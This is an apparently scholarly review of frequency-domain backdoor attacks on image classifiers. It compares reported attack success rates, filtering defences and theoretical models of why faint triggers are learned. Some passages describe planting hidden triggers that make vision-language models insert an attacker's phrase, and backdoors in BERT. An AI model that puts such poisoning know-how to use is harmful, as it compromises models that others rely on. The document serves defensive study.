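These results conflict with FTrojan's table less than they seem to. Qiao and colleagues searched for a combination of frequencies and strengths that a partly trained network learned well, instead of fixing them in advance. Their results therefore show that some faint low-frequency triggers are easy to learn, but a typical one may not be. They also trained a different network, a variant of ResNet-18, for 200 epochs. Their definition of "low" is also broader. In a 32 by 32 grid, a square with 18.3% of the coefficients is nearly 14 coefficients wide, so it includes position (12, 12), which Wang, Yao and colleagues count as a middle frequency.

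The trigger's strength also affected how often the attack worked. When Qiao and colleagues cut the maximum change per frequency on GTSRB to a fifth of its usual value, the attack success rate was 77% with one frequency changed and 92.8% with four. At a fiftieth of the usual value, the rate fell below 20%.

FIBA, an attack designed for medical images, mixes the low-frequency content of another picture into each altered image. In Hammoud and Ghanem's tests on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 90% to 96% of images, depending on the share of training images altered. This is good evidence that CNNs can learn low-frequency triggers. However, FIBA's mean squared change to the pixels was well over a hundred times FTrojan's, so the tests provide little evidence about faint low-frequency triggers.

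### Smoothing as a causal test

A high success rate does not prove that a network recognises the trigger by its frequency. If the network does, removing that frequency should stop the backdoor from working. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this by smoothing the training images.

The convolution theorem predicts the effect of a filter on each coefficient. For example, a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter might have weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 along each axis. It then multiplies a wave that advances by an angle $w$ per pixel in both directions by

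$$\Big(\frac{1+\cos w}{2}\Big)^2$$

Apart from small effects at the borders, this leaves 30% of the coefficient at (15, 15) and almost none of the one at (31, 31), but 93% of a coefficient at (4, 4).

A 3 by 3 Gaussian filter cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from 99.97% to 26.4%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 87.1% to 69.7%. The damage to the network probably doesn't explain the drop in attack success, which also fell in two tests where clean accuracy stayed higher. On GTSRB, the same filter cut attack success to 8.5% while clean accuracy stayed at 90.8%. On CIFAR-10, BM3D, a more selective way to remove noise, cut attack success to 15.8% and lowered clean accuracy by five points.

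Qiao and colleagues provide a better control, because they applied the same filters to triggers at different frequencies. They filtered the test images instead of the training images, and compared their low-frequency trigger with FTrojan and with a version of their own trigger that could use the whole spectrum. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was (in per cent):

| Treatment of the test images | Low-frequency trigger | FTrojan | Whole-spectrum trigger |
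|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Gaussian filter, 3 by 3 | 98.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Wiener filter, 3 by 3 | 98.2 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| BM3D, weakest setting | 99.1 | 15.8 | 13.6 |
| JPEG compression, quality 90% | 89.8 | 9.4 | 9.5 |

The Gaussian filter reduced clean accuracy to between 68% and 72% for all three networks, but only the low-frequency trigger kept working. General damage to the images therefore cannot explain why the other two triggers failed. Their networks must have depended on detail that the filter removed.

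FTrojan's success rates under BM3D and its results on MNIST and GTSRB without filtering match those in the original paper to two decimal places, so the later paper is not a fully independent replication. The Gaussian filter results differ, perhaps because one paper filtered training images and the other filtered test images.

More than four fifths of the positions available to the whole-spectrum trigger lay outside the low band, so even a random search would mostly have chosen positions there. The trigger's dependence on high frequencies therefore doesn't show that they are easier to exploit.

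### The frequencies of pixel triggers

Most backdoor attacks define the trigger in pixels. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues examined eight such triggers, including the BadNets square, a watermark, a faint overlay of another picture and patterns optimised to be hard to see. They averaged the DCT spectra of up to 10,000 images with and without each trigger, and found that all eight added strong high-frequency content.

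They trace the triggers' high-frequency content to several causes. A small patch is concentrated in a few pixels, so its energy spreads over many frequencies. A large overlay has little to do with the picture beneath it, which makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Some of the optimised patterns are themselves high-frequency. One trigger changed a person's facial expression with an image-generating network, and such networks leave high-frequency traces when they enlarge an image from a coarse grid.

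To see how distinctive these traces are, Zeng, Park and colleagues trained classifiers to separate clean images from triggered ones. The classifiers saw none of the test triggers during training. They learned from images with random blocks, noise, shadows or overlays. The table shows the share of triggered images that they caught, in per cent:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, from pixels | CIFAR-10, from DCT | GTSRB, from DCT | PubFig, from DCT |
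|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | 1.4 | 90.5 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Patch cut from a natural image | 10.2 | 99.6 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Faint overlay of another picture | 30.9 | 96.3 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Watermark | 72.2 | 99.99 | 100 | 100 |

Using DCT coefficients, the classifiers had an average detection rate of 98.5%. Half of the test images were clean, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the overall accuracy. The classifiers wrongly flagged about 2% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1% on PubFig, but 12% on GTSRB. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and then applied to GTSRB flagged well over half of the clean images. Evidently, the level of high-frequency content that counts as unusually strong depends on the data set.

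The classifiers that did poorly on pixels had to recognise triggers they had never seen, so their results do not show that CNNs need the coefficients to pick up frequency patterns. A backdoored network trains on the same trigger it later has to detect, and FTrojan's networks learned to do this from pixels.

*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) also found that a pixel-block trigger changed one frequency band, apparently a high one, more than any other.

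A network does not necessarily use a high-frequency trace in an image. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, the BadNets square succeeded on at least 96% of images after JPEG compression at 90% quality, the 3 by 3 Wiener filter or the weakest BM3D setting, each of which disabled FTrojan. The Gaussian filter reduced the square's success to 15%. A network can therefore recognise the square without much of its finest detail, though apparently not after every kind of blur.

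Zeng, Park and colleagues also made "smooth" triggers without high-frequency traces. Triggers made by applying a low-pass filter to random patches and photographs had an average success rate of 75.5% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%. They then used the gradients of a trained network to find a smooth pattern that pushed images towards one label. With 10% of the training images altered, this pattern succeeded on 97.3% of test images, and clean accuracy was 84.5%. On GTSRB it succeeded on 97.9%.

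The network learned the optimised pattern well before it learned most of the ordinary classes. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate reached about 95% within one epoch, when training accuracy was still below 30%. The network learned the pattern quickly because it was built from features that already influenced a trained network of the same kind. Low frequency alone cannot explain the speed, because the simple filtered triggers took more epochs to learn.

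### Frequencies chosen by sensitivity

If networks learn triggers most easily at the frequencies they already react to, a heat map should help predict which triggers work. Hammoud and Ghanem tested this by training a network on clean images and making its Fourier heat map. In a small share of the training images, they replaced the coefficients at the most sensitive frequencies with fixed values. They then trained a new network on the altered and clean images together.

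For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they compared the most sensitive frequencies with random ones and with the least sensitive ones. The typical pixel change in this table comes from the signal-to-noise ratios in their paper:

| Frequencies | Typical pixel change (levels out of 255) | Success with 1% of images altered (%) | Success with 2% altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 1.1 | 87.7 | 98.0 |
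| Random, first set | 1.1 | 53.9 | 60.5 |
| Random, second set | 1.2 | 56.9 | 66.1 |
| Least sensitive, weaker trigger | 0.7 | 22.6 | 56.0 |
| Least sensitive, stronger trigger | 7.0 | 0.3 | 92.8 |

Only the random sets are comparable in strength to the sensitive frequencies, and they did clearly worse. But the random sets covered about 0.5% of all frequencies and the sensitive set about 2%, so the sensitive trigger may have been easier to learn because it had more components. The last row is hard to interpret, but it suggests that learning can depend on a sharp threshold, since a fairly strong trigger failed completely with 1% of the images altered and succeeded with 2%.

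Hammoud and Ghanem attribute the advantage to the network's reliance on its most sensitive frequencies to classify images, which means it can easily learn a trigger there. However, frequencies chosen for other networks worked no less well. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 0.4% of the images altered, learned triggers designed for three other CNNs with success rates between 93.6% and 95.2%, compared with 85.1% for its own trigger in the main experiment. Sensitivity could still play a part, because CNNs trained on the same images may have similar heat maps, but it need not be the sensitivity of the particular network.

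In heat maps made after the attack, a network that had learned a trigger at random frequencies showed isolated spots of high sensitivity at those frequencies. When the trigger was placed at the frequencies to which the network had been least sensitive, its sensitivity to them rose sharply. Learning a trigger can therefore create new sensitivity, which fits the earlier evidence that networks can learn from frequencies they used to ignore.

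The type of CNN made a large difference when there were few altered images. On CIFAR-10, attack success was (in per cent):

| Network | 0.1% altered | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 87.0 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| WideResNet-34 | 84.9 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.6 | 87.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.5 | 72.3 | 85.1 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
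| ResNet-34 | 0.8 | 66.5 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 99.6 |
| VGG19 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 99.4 | 99.8 |

VGG19 is the only network in the table without skip connections or similar links between layers. Hammoud and Ghanem suggest that a faint signal gets diluted as it passes through such a network. Their ImageNet results do not fit this explanation well. With 0.5% of the images altered, VGG19 learned its trigger with 92.0% success, while ResNet-18 had only 0.2% success. FTrojan's plain six-layer CNN also learned its trigger with 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 images altered. Each network in the table had a trigger based on its own heat map, so differences between the triggers may explain some of the variation.

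### Models other than ordinary CNNs

FTrojan's tests cover only CNNs, so they cannot show whether convolution is necessary. Wu and Zhang (2025), in *BadViM*, attacked Vision Mamba, which cuts an image into patches and reads them one after another while updating a running summary called the hidden state. Their trigger was a random mixture of waves at the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive. They also attacked VMamba, a related design, MambaOut, which drops the hidden state and works more like a CNN, and ResNet-18:

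| Model | Success on CIFAR-10 (%) | Success on 100 ImageNet classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Mamba | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| VMamba | 99.5 | 99.97 |
| MambaOut | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.98 | 99.8 |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one point in every case. Wu and Zhang argue that Vision Mamba's memory of a trigger confined to one patch gradually fades, whereas a wave across the image renews its effect in every patch. This may be true of Vision Mamba, but MambaOut and ResNet-18 have no such memory and also learned the trigger.

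The experiment is weaker evidence about learning than FTrojan's because the attacker controlled the training as well as the data, and added a term to the loss that pulled the model's internal values for triggered images towards those of the chosen class. Wu and Zhang also did not compare frequency bands. Vision Mamba is not entirely free of convolution, since its blocks include a short one-dimensional filter that slides along the sequence of patches.

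*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) planted frequency triggers in three vision-language models. Each altered image kept its own phases but took part of its amplitudes at chosen frequencies from another picture. The models learned to insert a phrase chosen by the attacker into their answers when the trigger was present. When captioning Flickr8k photographs, BLIP-2 inserted the phrase 99.6% of the time, InstructBLIP 99.8% and LLaVA 98.4%. On the more varied COCO images, the rates were 89.3%, 83.6% and 54.5%.

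The attack left these models' vision transformers unchanged and trained only the small module that passes their output to the language model. The transformers' ordinary output must therefore already have contained enough information to detect the trigger. Kitessa and Zhao found that a linear formula can partly recover the energy in each frequency band from such models. This result goes further, because the information was enough to control the language model's output. The attack needed far more altered data than FTrojan, though, with the trigger in 40% of the training pairs.

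Prodhan and colleagues then kept the trained models fixed and limited the trigger to one band at a time:

| Band left in the trigger | InstructBLIP success (%) | LLaVA success (%) | BLIP-2 success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| Middle | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| High | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

This experiment tested something different from FTrojan's, although the results appear to be opposite. The models had learned the complete trigger, and the test measured which part of it still activated the backdoor. It does not show whether the models could have learned a trigger limited to the middle or high band from the start. The three parts also differed greatly in strength. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so swapping amplitudes between them changes those frequencies most. According to the signal-to-noise ratios that Prodhan and colleagues report, the mean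 squared change from the low-band trigger was 43 times that from the middle-band trigger and 70 times that from the high-band trigger.

In another of their tests, strength alone had a large effect. The test varied how much of the other picture's amplitude went into the chosen frequencies. At a share of 5%, the success rate was between 20% and 32% for the three models. At 25%, it was 55% for LLaVA, 94% for InstructBLIP and 99% for BLIP-2.

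Blurring the test images gave less consistent results. On Flickr8k, the trigger still worked 76% of the time with InstructBLIP and 62% with BLIP-2, as expected if the backdoor relied mostly on low frequencies. With LLaVA, the success rate fell from 98.4% to 8.5%, even though the low band alone had activated its backdoor more than half the time. LLaVA may depend on a combination of bands, or the blur may have disturbed its image features in some other way.

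## Why a faint pattern in a quiet frequency band is easy to learn

At equal strength, FTrojan's triggers worked better at middle and high image frequencies than at low ones, although CNNs often learn low frequencies first. A likely reason is that photographs vary much less at high frequencies, so a small fixed change stands out more there. A model with one coefficient and a linear detector illustrates this effect with a formula. The model leaves out most of what a CNN does, but more complete theories give nearly the same formula.

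### Small in every pixel, large in one coefficient

Adding 30 to one coefficient of a 32 by 32 DCT changes no pixel by more than 1.9 levels out of 255. Changing two coefficients, as FTrojan does by default, adds a pattern with energy 2 × 30² = 1,800. Spread over 1,024 pixels, that is a mean squared error of 1.76, which corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of

$$10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{1.76}\approx 45.7\ \text{decibels}$$

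Wang, Yao and colleagues report the same figure for CIFAR-10 when they put the trigger in the red, green and blue channels, so their "strength of 30" evidently uses the same scaling.

A detector that looked at a single pixel would almost certainly miss the trigger, because a pixel's brightness can easily vary by 60 levels between images. A detector can instead multiply the whole image by the trigger's cosine pattern and add up the products, which is how the DCT calculates the coefficient. All 1,024 tiny changes then increase the sum, by a total of 30. Whether 30 is a lot depends on how much this sum varies among unaltered images.

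### Signal and background

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the coefficient among unaltered images, $a$ the strength of the trigger, and $e$ the share of training images that contain it. For each image, let $t$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. Measured from its usual average, the coefficient is

$$c=n+a\,t$$

where $n$ is the natural variation, which has standard deviation $s$ and is unrelated to $t$. A linear detector outputs $wc+b$, and least squares chooses $w$ and $b$ to bring this output as close as possible to $t$. The best weight is the covariance of $c$ and $t$ divided by the variance of $c$. Since the variance of $t$ is $e(1-e)$, this gives

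$$w=\frac{e(1-e)\,a}{s^2+e(1-e)\,a^2}$$

The trigger raises $c$ by $a$, so it raises the output by

$$R=wa=\frac{e(1-e)\,a^2}{s^2+e(1-e)\,a^2}$$

A perfect detector would have R = 1. The table compares a quiet band with a loud one for a = 30 and e = 0.05, which are FTrojan's settings for small images. The last two rows assume that the natural variation follows a bell curve and that the detector flags every image with c above 15, halfway between the two averages.

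| | Quiet band, s = 3 | Loud band, s = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger strength divided by s | 10 | 0.5 |
| Response R | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Triggered images flagged | almost all | 60% |
| Clean images flagged | almost none | 40% |

The two values of s are examples, not measurements. Under the inverse-square law, a spread 20 times smaller corresponds to a frequency 20 times higher.

A larger weight strengthens the response to the trigger, but it also passes more natural variation into the output, which causes errors on all other images. In the loud band, these errors outweigh the benefit almost as soon as the weight starts to grow. Even with the trigger in half of the training set, R would be only 0.06 there, whereas in the quiet band about 1% of the images is enough for R = 0.5.

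### The same early speed, a different final level

Gradient descent finds this weight gradually. If w starts at zero and b always takes its best value, each step of size μ adds

$$\mu\big[e(1-e)\,a-(s^2+e(1-e)\,a^2)\,w\big]$$

to w. The spread s appears only in the part multiplied by w, which is zero at the start, so the first step is the same in both bands. For μ = 0.0001, the response to the trigger then develops as follows:

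| Steps | Quiet band | Loud band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

The detector in the loud band settles sooner, but only because its final weight is so small. This agrees with Hacohen and Weinshall's finding that linear networks reach their final weights first along the components with the most variance. Settling sooner therefore doesn't help a trigger at low frequencies if the final weight there is tiny.

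### Comparison with the measured success rates

Under the inverse-square law, R rises with a DCT position's distance from (0, 0). Across FTrojan's nine single-coefficient tests, the rank correlation between this distance and attack success is 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on GTSRB. This is a weak test, because any explanation in which success rises with image frequency would predict the same ranking.

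The model does not explain the dip at (8, 8) on CIFAR-10, because photographs are unlikely to vary more there than at (4, 4), where the trigger did far better. The cause may be a sharp threshold in training, like the one in Hammoud and Ghanem's tests. Near such a threshold, chance differences between training runs could determine the outcome.

Qiao and colleagues' faint low-frequency triggers almost always succeeded, which is harder to reconcile with the model. Their search may have selected the quieter coefficients near the top of the low band, or a combination that is rare in photographs.

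The model helps to explain why FTrojan succeeded less often in the red, green and blue channels. Adding the same amount to all three changes only brightness, which usually varies more in photographs than colour does. The trigger was weaker, and it also had to stand out against more background variation.

### What the model leaves out

The linear detector underestimates how easily a network can learn the trigger when few images contain it. With 0.1% of the images altered and s = 3, R is only 0.09, yet FTrojan succeeded at that share on CIFAR-10. A network with nonlinear steps can filter out ordinary variation and respond only when the coefficient passes some level. In the quiet band, a level of 15 is five standard deviations from the average, so even a rare trigger could be easy to separate from unaltered images.

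Convolution can both hinder and help a network learn a faint pattern. A small filter cannot isolate one coefficient, so it also lets in background from neighbouring frequencies, which later layers have to remove. But small shared filters helped networks learn the faint patterns in Caro and colleagues' experiments, and the model does not explain why.

Normalisation could change the learning speed. If a layer divided each coefficient by its natural spread $s$, the early speed would be proportional to $(a/s)^2$, and the network would learn the pattern in the quiet band faster from the first step. Real normalisation layers rescale whole channels instead of single frequencies, so their effect is probably weaker.

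Coefficients can also vary together, so a detector can use one to predict part of the natural variation in another and subtract it. For a trigger along a direction $v$ of length 1, the ratio $a^2/s^2$ becomes $a^2\,v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$, where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the unaltered images. Suppose two coefficients each have a spread of 60 and a correlation of 0.99. For a trigger in only one of them, this subtraction reduces the effective spread to 8.5 and raises R from 0.01 to 0.37. A low-frequency trigger can therefore stand out if it breaks a strong correlation, for example between colour channels.

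### Theories of the best direction

Two theoretical studies suggest that an attacker using a trigger of fixed length should choose the direction in which clean data vary least. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this direction is best for classes with bell-curve distributions. It defines an attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the backdoored model's errors on clean and triggered inputs shrink at least as fast as a clean model's errors on clean inputs. To succeed in that direction, the trigger's squared length must be at least of the order of the logarithm of the number of training examples. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size works there.

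They use this last result to explain why invisible triggers can succeed. But storing an image limits how faint a trigger can be in practice, because rounding pixels to whole levels generally adds noise with a spread of about 0.3 to every DCT coefficient. FTrojan's strength of 30 is far above this limit.

Their simulation is less decisive than the theorem. In its two-dimensional data, a trigger worked best at right angles to the line joining the two classes, but this was also the direction with the least variance, so either property could explain the result. On CIFAR-10, they found that three newer attacks changed low-variance dimensions more than BadNets did, relative to those dimensions' natural spread.

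In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for linear classifiers when the number of input values is comparable to the number of training examples. Their proof for squared error assumes that the trigger direction is almost unrelated to the difference between the classes.

They also tested a nonlinear CNN, a ResNet-18 trained to tell CIFAR-10 airplanes from automobiles, with the trigger in 5% of the training images. They placed the trigger along each of 20 principal components in turn and did 25 training runs for each. The trigger always had the same length, equivalent to a typical change of 2.3 levels per pixel value, which is almost exactly the energy of FTrojan's default trigger on CIFAR-10, judging by its signal-to-noise ratio. The attack worked best along the low-variance components.

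This is the most direct evidence that a quiet background makes a trigger easier for a CNN to learn. But the quiet components of photographs are mostly high-frequency, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of low variance from that of high frequency. One way to separate them would be to swap the images' low and high frequencies, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did in their study of ordinary classes, and then plant triggers in the swapped images.

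Flynn and colleagues also found that a stronger trigger in training can weaken an attack if the test-time trigger stays the same. The same effect appears in the one-coefficient model. Its weight w is largest when $a=s/\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, which is about 14 for s = 3 and e = 0.05. Above that value, a smaller weight is enough to fit the altered training images, so the detector reacts less to a weak trigger at test time. FTrojan uses the same strength in training and testing, and in that case R always rises with strength.

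### A neuron that learns the trigger's direction

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, add a simple nonlinear feature and still obtain exact formulas. They study one artificial neuron,

$$f(x)=w^\top x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2+c$$

where $w^\top x$ is the usual weighted sum of the inputs and c is now a constant. The feature $u^\top x$ is another weighted sum, which the neuron squares. If β is zero, the neuron is a linear classifier.

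The theory makes several assumptions:

- The two classes form bell-curve clouds with the same covariance Σ and opposite averages.
- The attacker adds the trigger to some examples of one class and gives them the other class's label.
- The neuron minimises the average squared error over unlimited data.
- For the main results, the trigger direction is statistically unrelated to the difference between the classes.

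Let $A=a\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ be the trigger's strength in units of the natural variation. For a single uncorrelated coefficient, A is simply a/s. Let S measure the separation of the classes, so that the best clean classifier has accuracy Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When altered images are rare and A is large, the attack success rate approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\,R\right),\qquad R_{\text{linear}}=\frac{eA^2}{1+eA^2},\qquad R_{\text{squared}}=\frac{eA^4}{2+eA^4}$$

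As before, e is the share of all training images that contain the trigger. Seddik and Seddik instead state the formulas with the share of one class, which is twice as large. For small e, the linear version of R is the same as in the one-coefficient model. With S = 1.5 (a clean accuracy of 93%), the linear formula gives a success rate of about 94% for the quiet band. For the loud band it gives 7%, barely above the error rate without an attack.

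The squared feature is more sensitive because the trigger enters the calculation twice. Without altered images, the best value of β is zero. Adding them pushes β below zero by an amount proportional to $eA^2$, and a triggered image then multiplies β by roughly another $A^2$. The total effect is proportional to $eA^4$, compared with $eA^2$ for the linear part.

This matters most when the attacker can alter few images. The table gives the strength A needed for 90% success when S = 1.5:

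| Share of all images altered | Linear classifier | Neuron with the squared feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.05% | 79 | 10.6 |

If the attacker alters a hundredth as many images, the trigger has to be 10 times stronger for the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times stronger for the neuron with the squared feature. FTrojan's strength of 30 corresponds to A = 10 if s = 3, so in this example altering about 0.06% of the images would be enough with the squared feature. That would fit FTrojan's success on CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the images altered, although the value of s is only assumed.

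In both cases clean accuracy changes very little, because the attack makes one class slightly easier to recognise and the other slightly harder, and these effects cancel to a first approximation. The attack's success rate also has the same upper limit in both cases, 98.5% for S = 1.5, but the squared feature reaches it with a weaker trigger.

The paper says that a trigger can be weaker along a direction of large variance, but its own formula implies the opposite. For a principal component with spread $s$, $v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$ equals $1/s^2$, so the required strength is proportional to $s$, and a trigger can be weaker in quiet directions, where $s$ is small. The paper's main experiments do not show which is correct, because they place the trigger only along the direction of largest variance.

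Those experiments used synthetic data and pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. For the image sets, Seddik and Seddik sampled points from bell-curve distributions fitted to the images, so the close match with the theory is only weak evidence that it holds for real photographs. On CIFAR-10, with the trigger in 1% of one class and a = 3 in the paper's units, the trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the squared feature and 28% without it. A neural network could also learn a weaker trigger when its internal features were free to change during training than when they stayed fixed.

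The theory's largest simplification is that it gives the neuron the best possible direction u for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else, its overlap with the best direction was 95% of the maximum at A = 4 but only 64% at A = 16. The success rate was still within 3 percentage points of the best achievable with any direction. This does not establish whether a CNN with millions of weights finds a trigger's direction as reliably.

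### The response frequency of a trigger rule

The frequency principle can also apply to triggers, but only through response frequency. Suppose a rule's output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the coefficient at (31, 31) rises by 30. Although this coefficient measures the finest pattern in the image, the output changes only once along the trigger's direction, like half a cycle of a wave 60 units long. A rule that depended on whether the same coefficient, rounded to a whole number, was odd or even would have a response frequency about 30 times as high.

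Networks should therefore learn the smooth rule much sooner than the odd-even one. The background also affects how complicated the rule must be. In the quiet band, clean and triggered images have clearly different coefficient values, so a response that changes gradually between the two groups is enough to separate them. In the loud band, the groups overlap, so the network has to combine the coefficient with other information, which may require a more complicated response.

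Whether the response frequency counts as low depends on the scale of comparison. FTrojan's default trigger moves a CIFAR-10 image about 127 levels in the space of all its pixel values. Two unrelated images are typically more than 4,000 levels apart in that space if their pixel values vary by about 60 levels. The label therefore has to change over a short distance compared with the distance between unrelated images, and a fainter trigger shortens it further. The principle favours a simple trigger rule over a complicated one, but it does not guarantee that a network learns the trigger before the ordinary classes.

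The available measurements of backdoor rules come from language models. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the language model BERT to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. The trigger was either a set of rare words such as "cf" or a fixed sentence. They used Xu and colleagues' averaging method to split the model's outputs into low and high response frequencies, separately for clean and triggered texts.

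For triggered texts, the low-frequency part made up nearly all of the output throughout training. The high-frequency part's share was typically about a hundredth of what it was for clean texts. After some early fluctuation, the low-frequency error fell much faster on triggered texts than on clean ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that networks learn backdoor rules quickly because these rules have lower response frequencies.

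The way they separated the texts weakens this conclusion. All triggered texts have the same label, so averaging their labels gives that same label, and the high-frequency part of the correct answer is zero whatever the trigger looks like. The method leaves out the boundary between clean and triggered texts, where the label changes. A network may also quickly learn to link a recurring word to a constant label for reasons unrelated to frequency.

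Wu and colleagues then built a defence that rescales the model's response frequencies so that it learns the clean rule sooner. The defence reduced the average success of several attacks to below 15%. But it also limits how much of the model can change and guides training with a few dozen examples known to be clean, so the rescaling may not explain all of the reduction.

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the fact that a backdoor maps many inputs to one output, while the ordinary task maps many inputs to many outputs. This is close to the objection that a constant label has no high-frequency part. The paper's defence identified 92% to 100% of the altered training examples by applying a DCT to the gradients that each example produces. Frequency here describes patterns in a grid of gradient values, not image frequency or response frequency.

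These results may not carry over to images, because a rare word is either present or absent, while a frequency trigger slightly shifts a quantity that varies in every photograph. To measure the response frequency of an image backdoor, researchers would have to analyse clean and triggered images together, so that the measurement includes the change of label between them.
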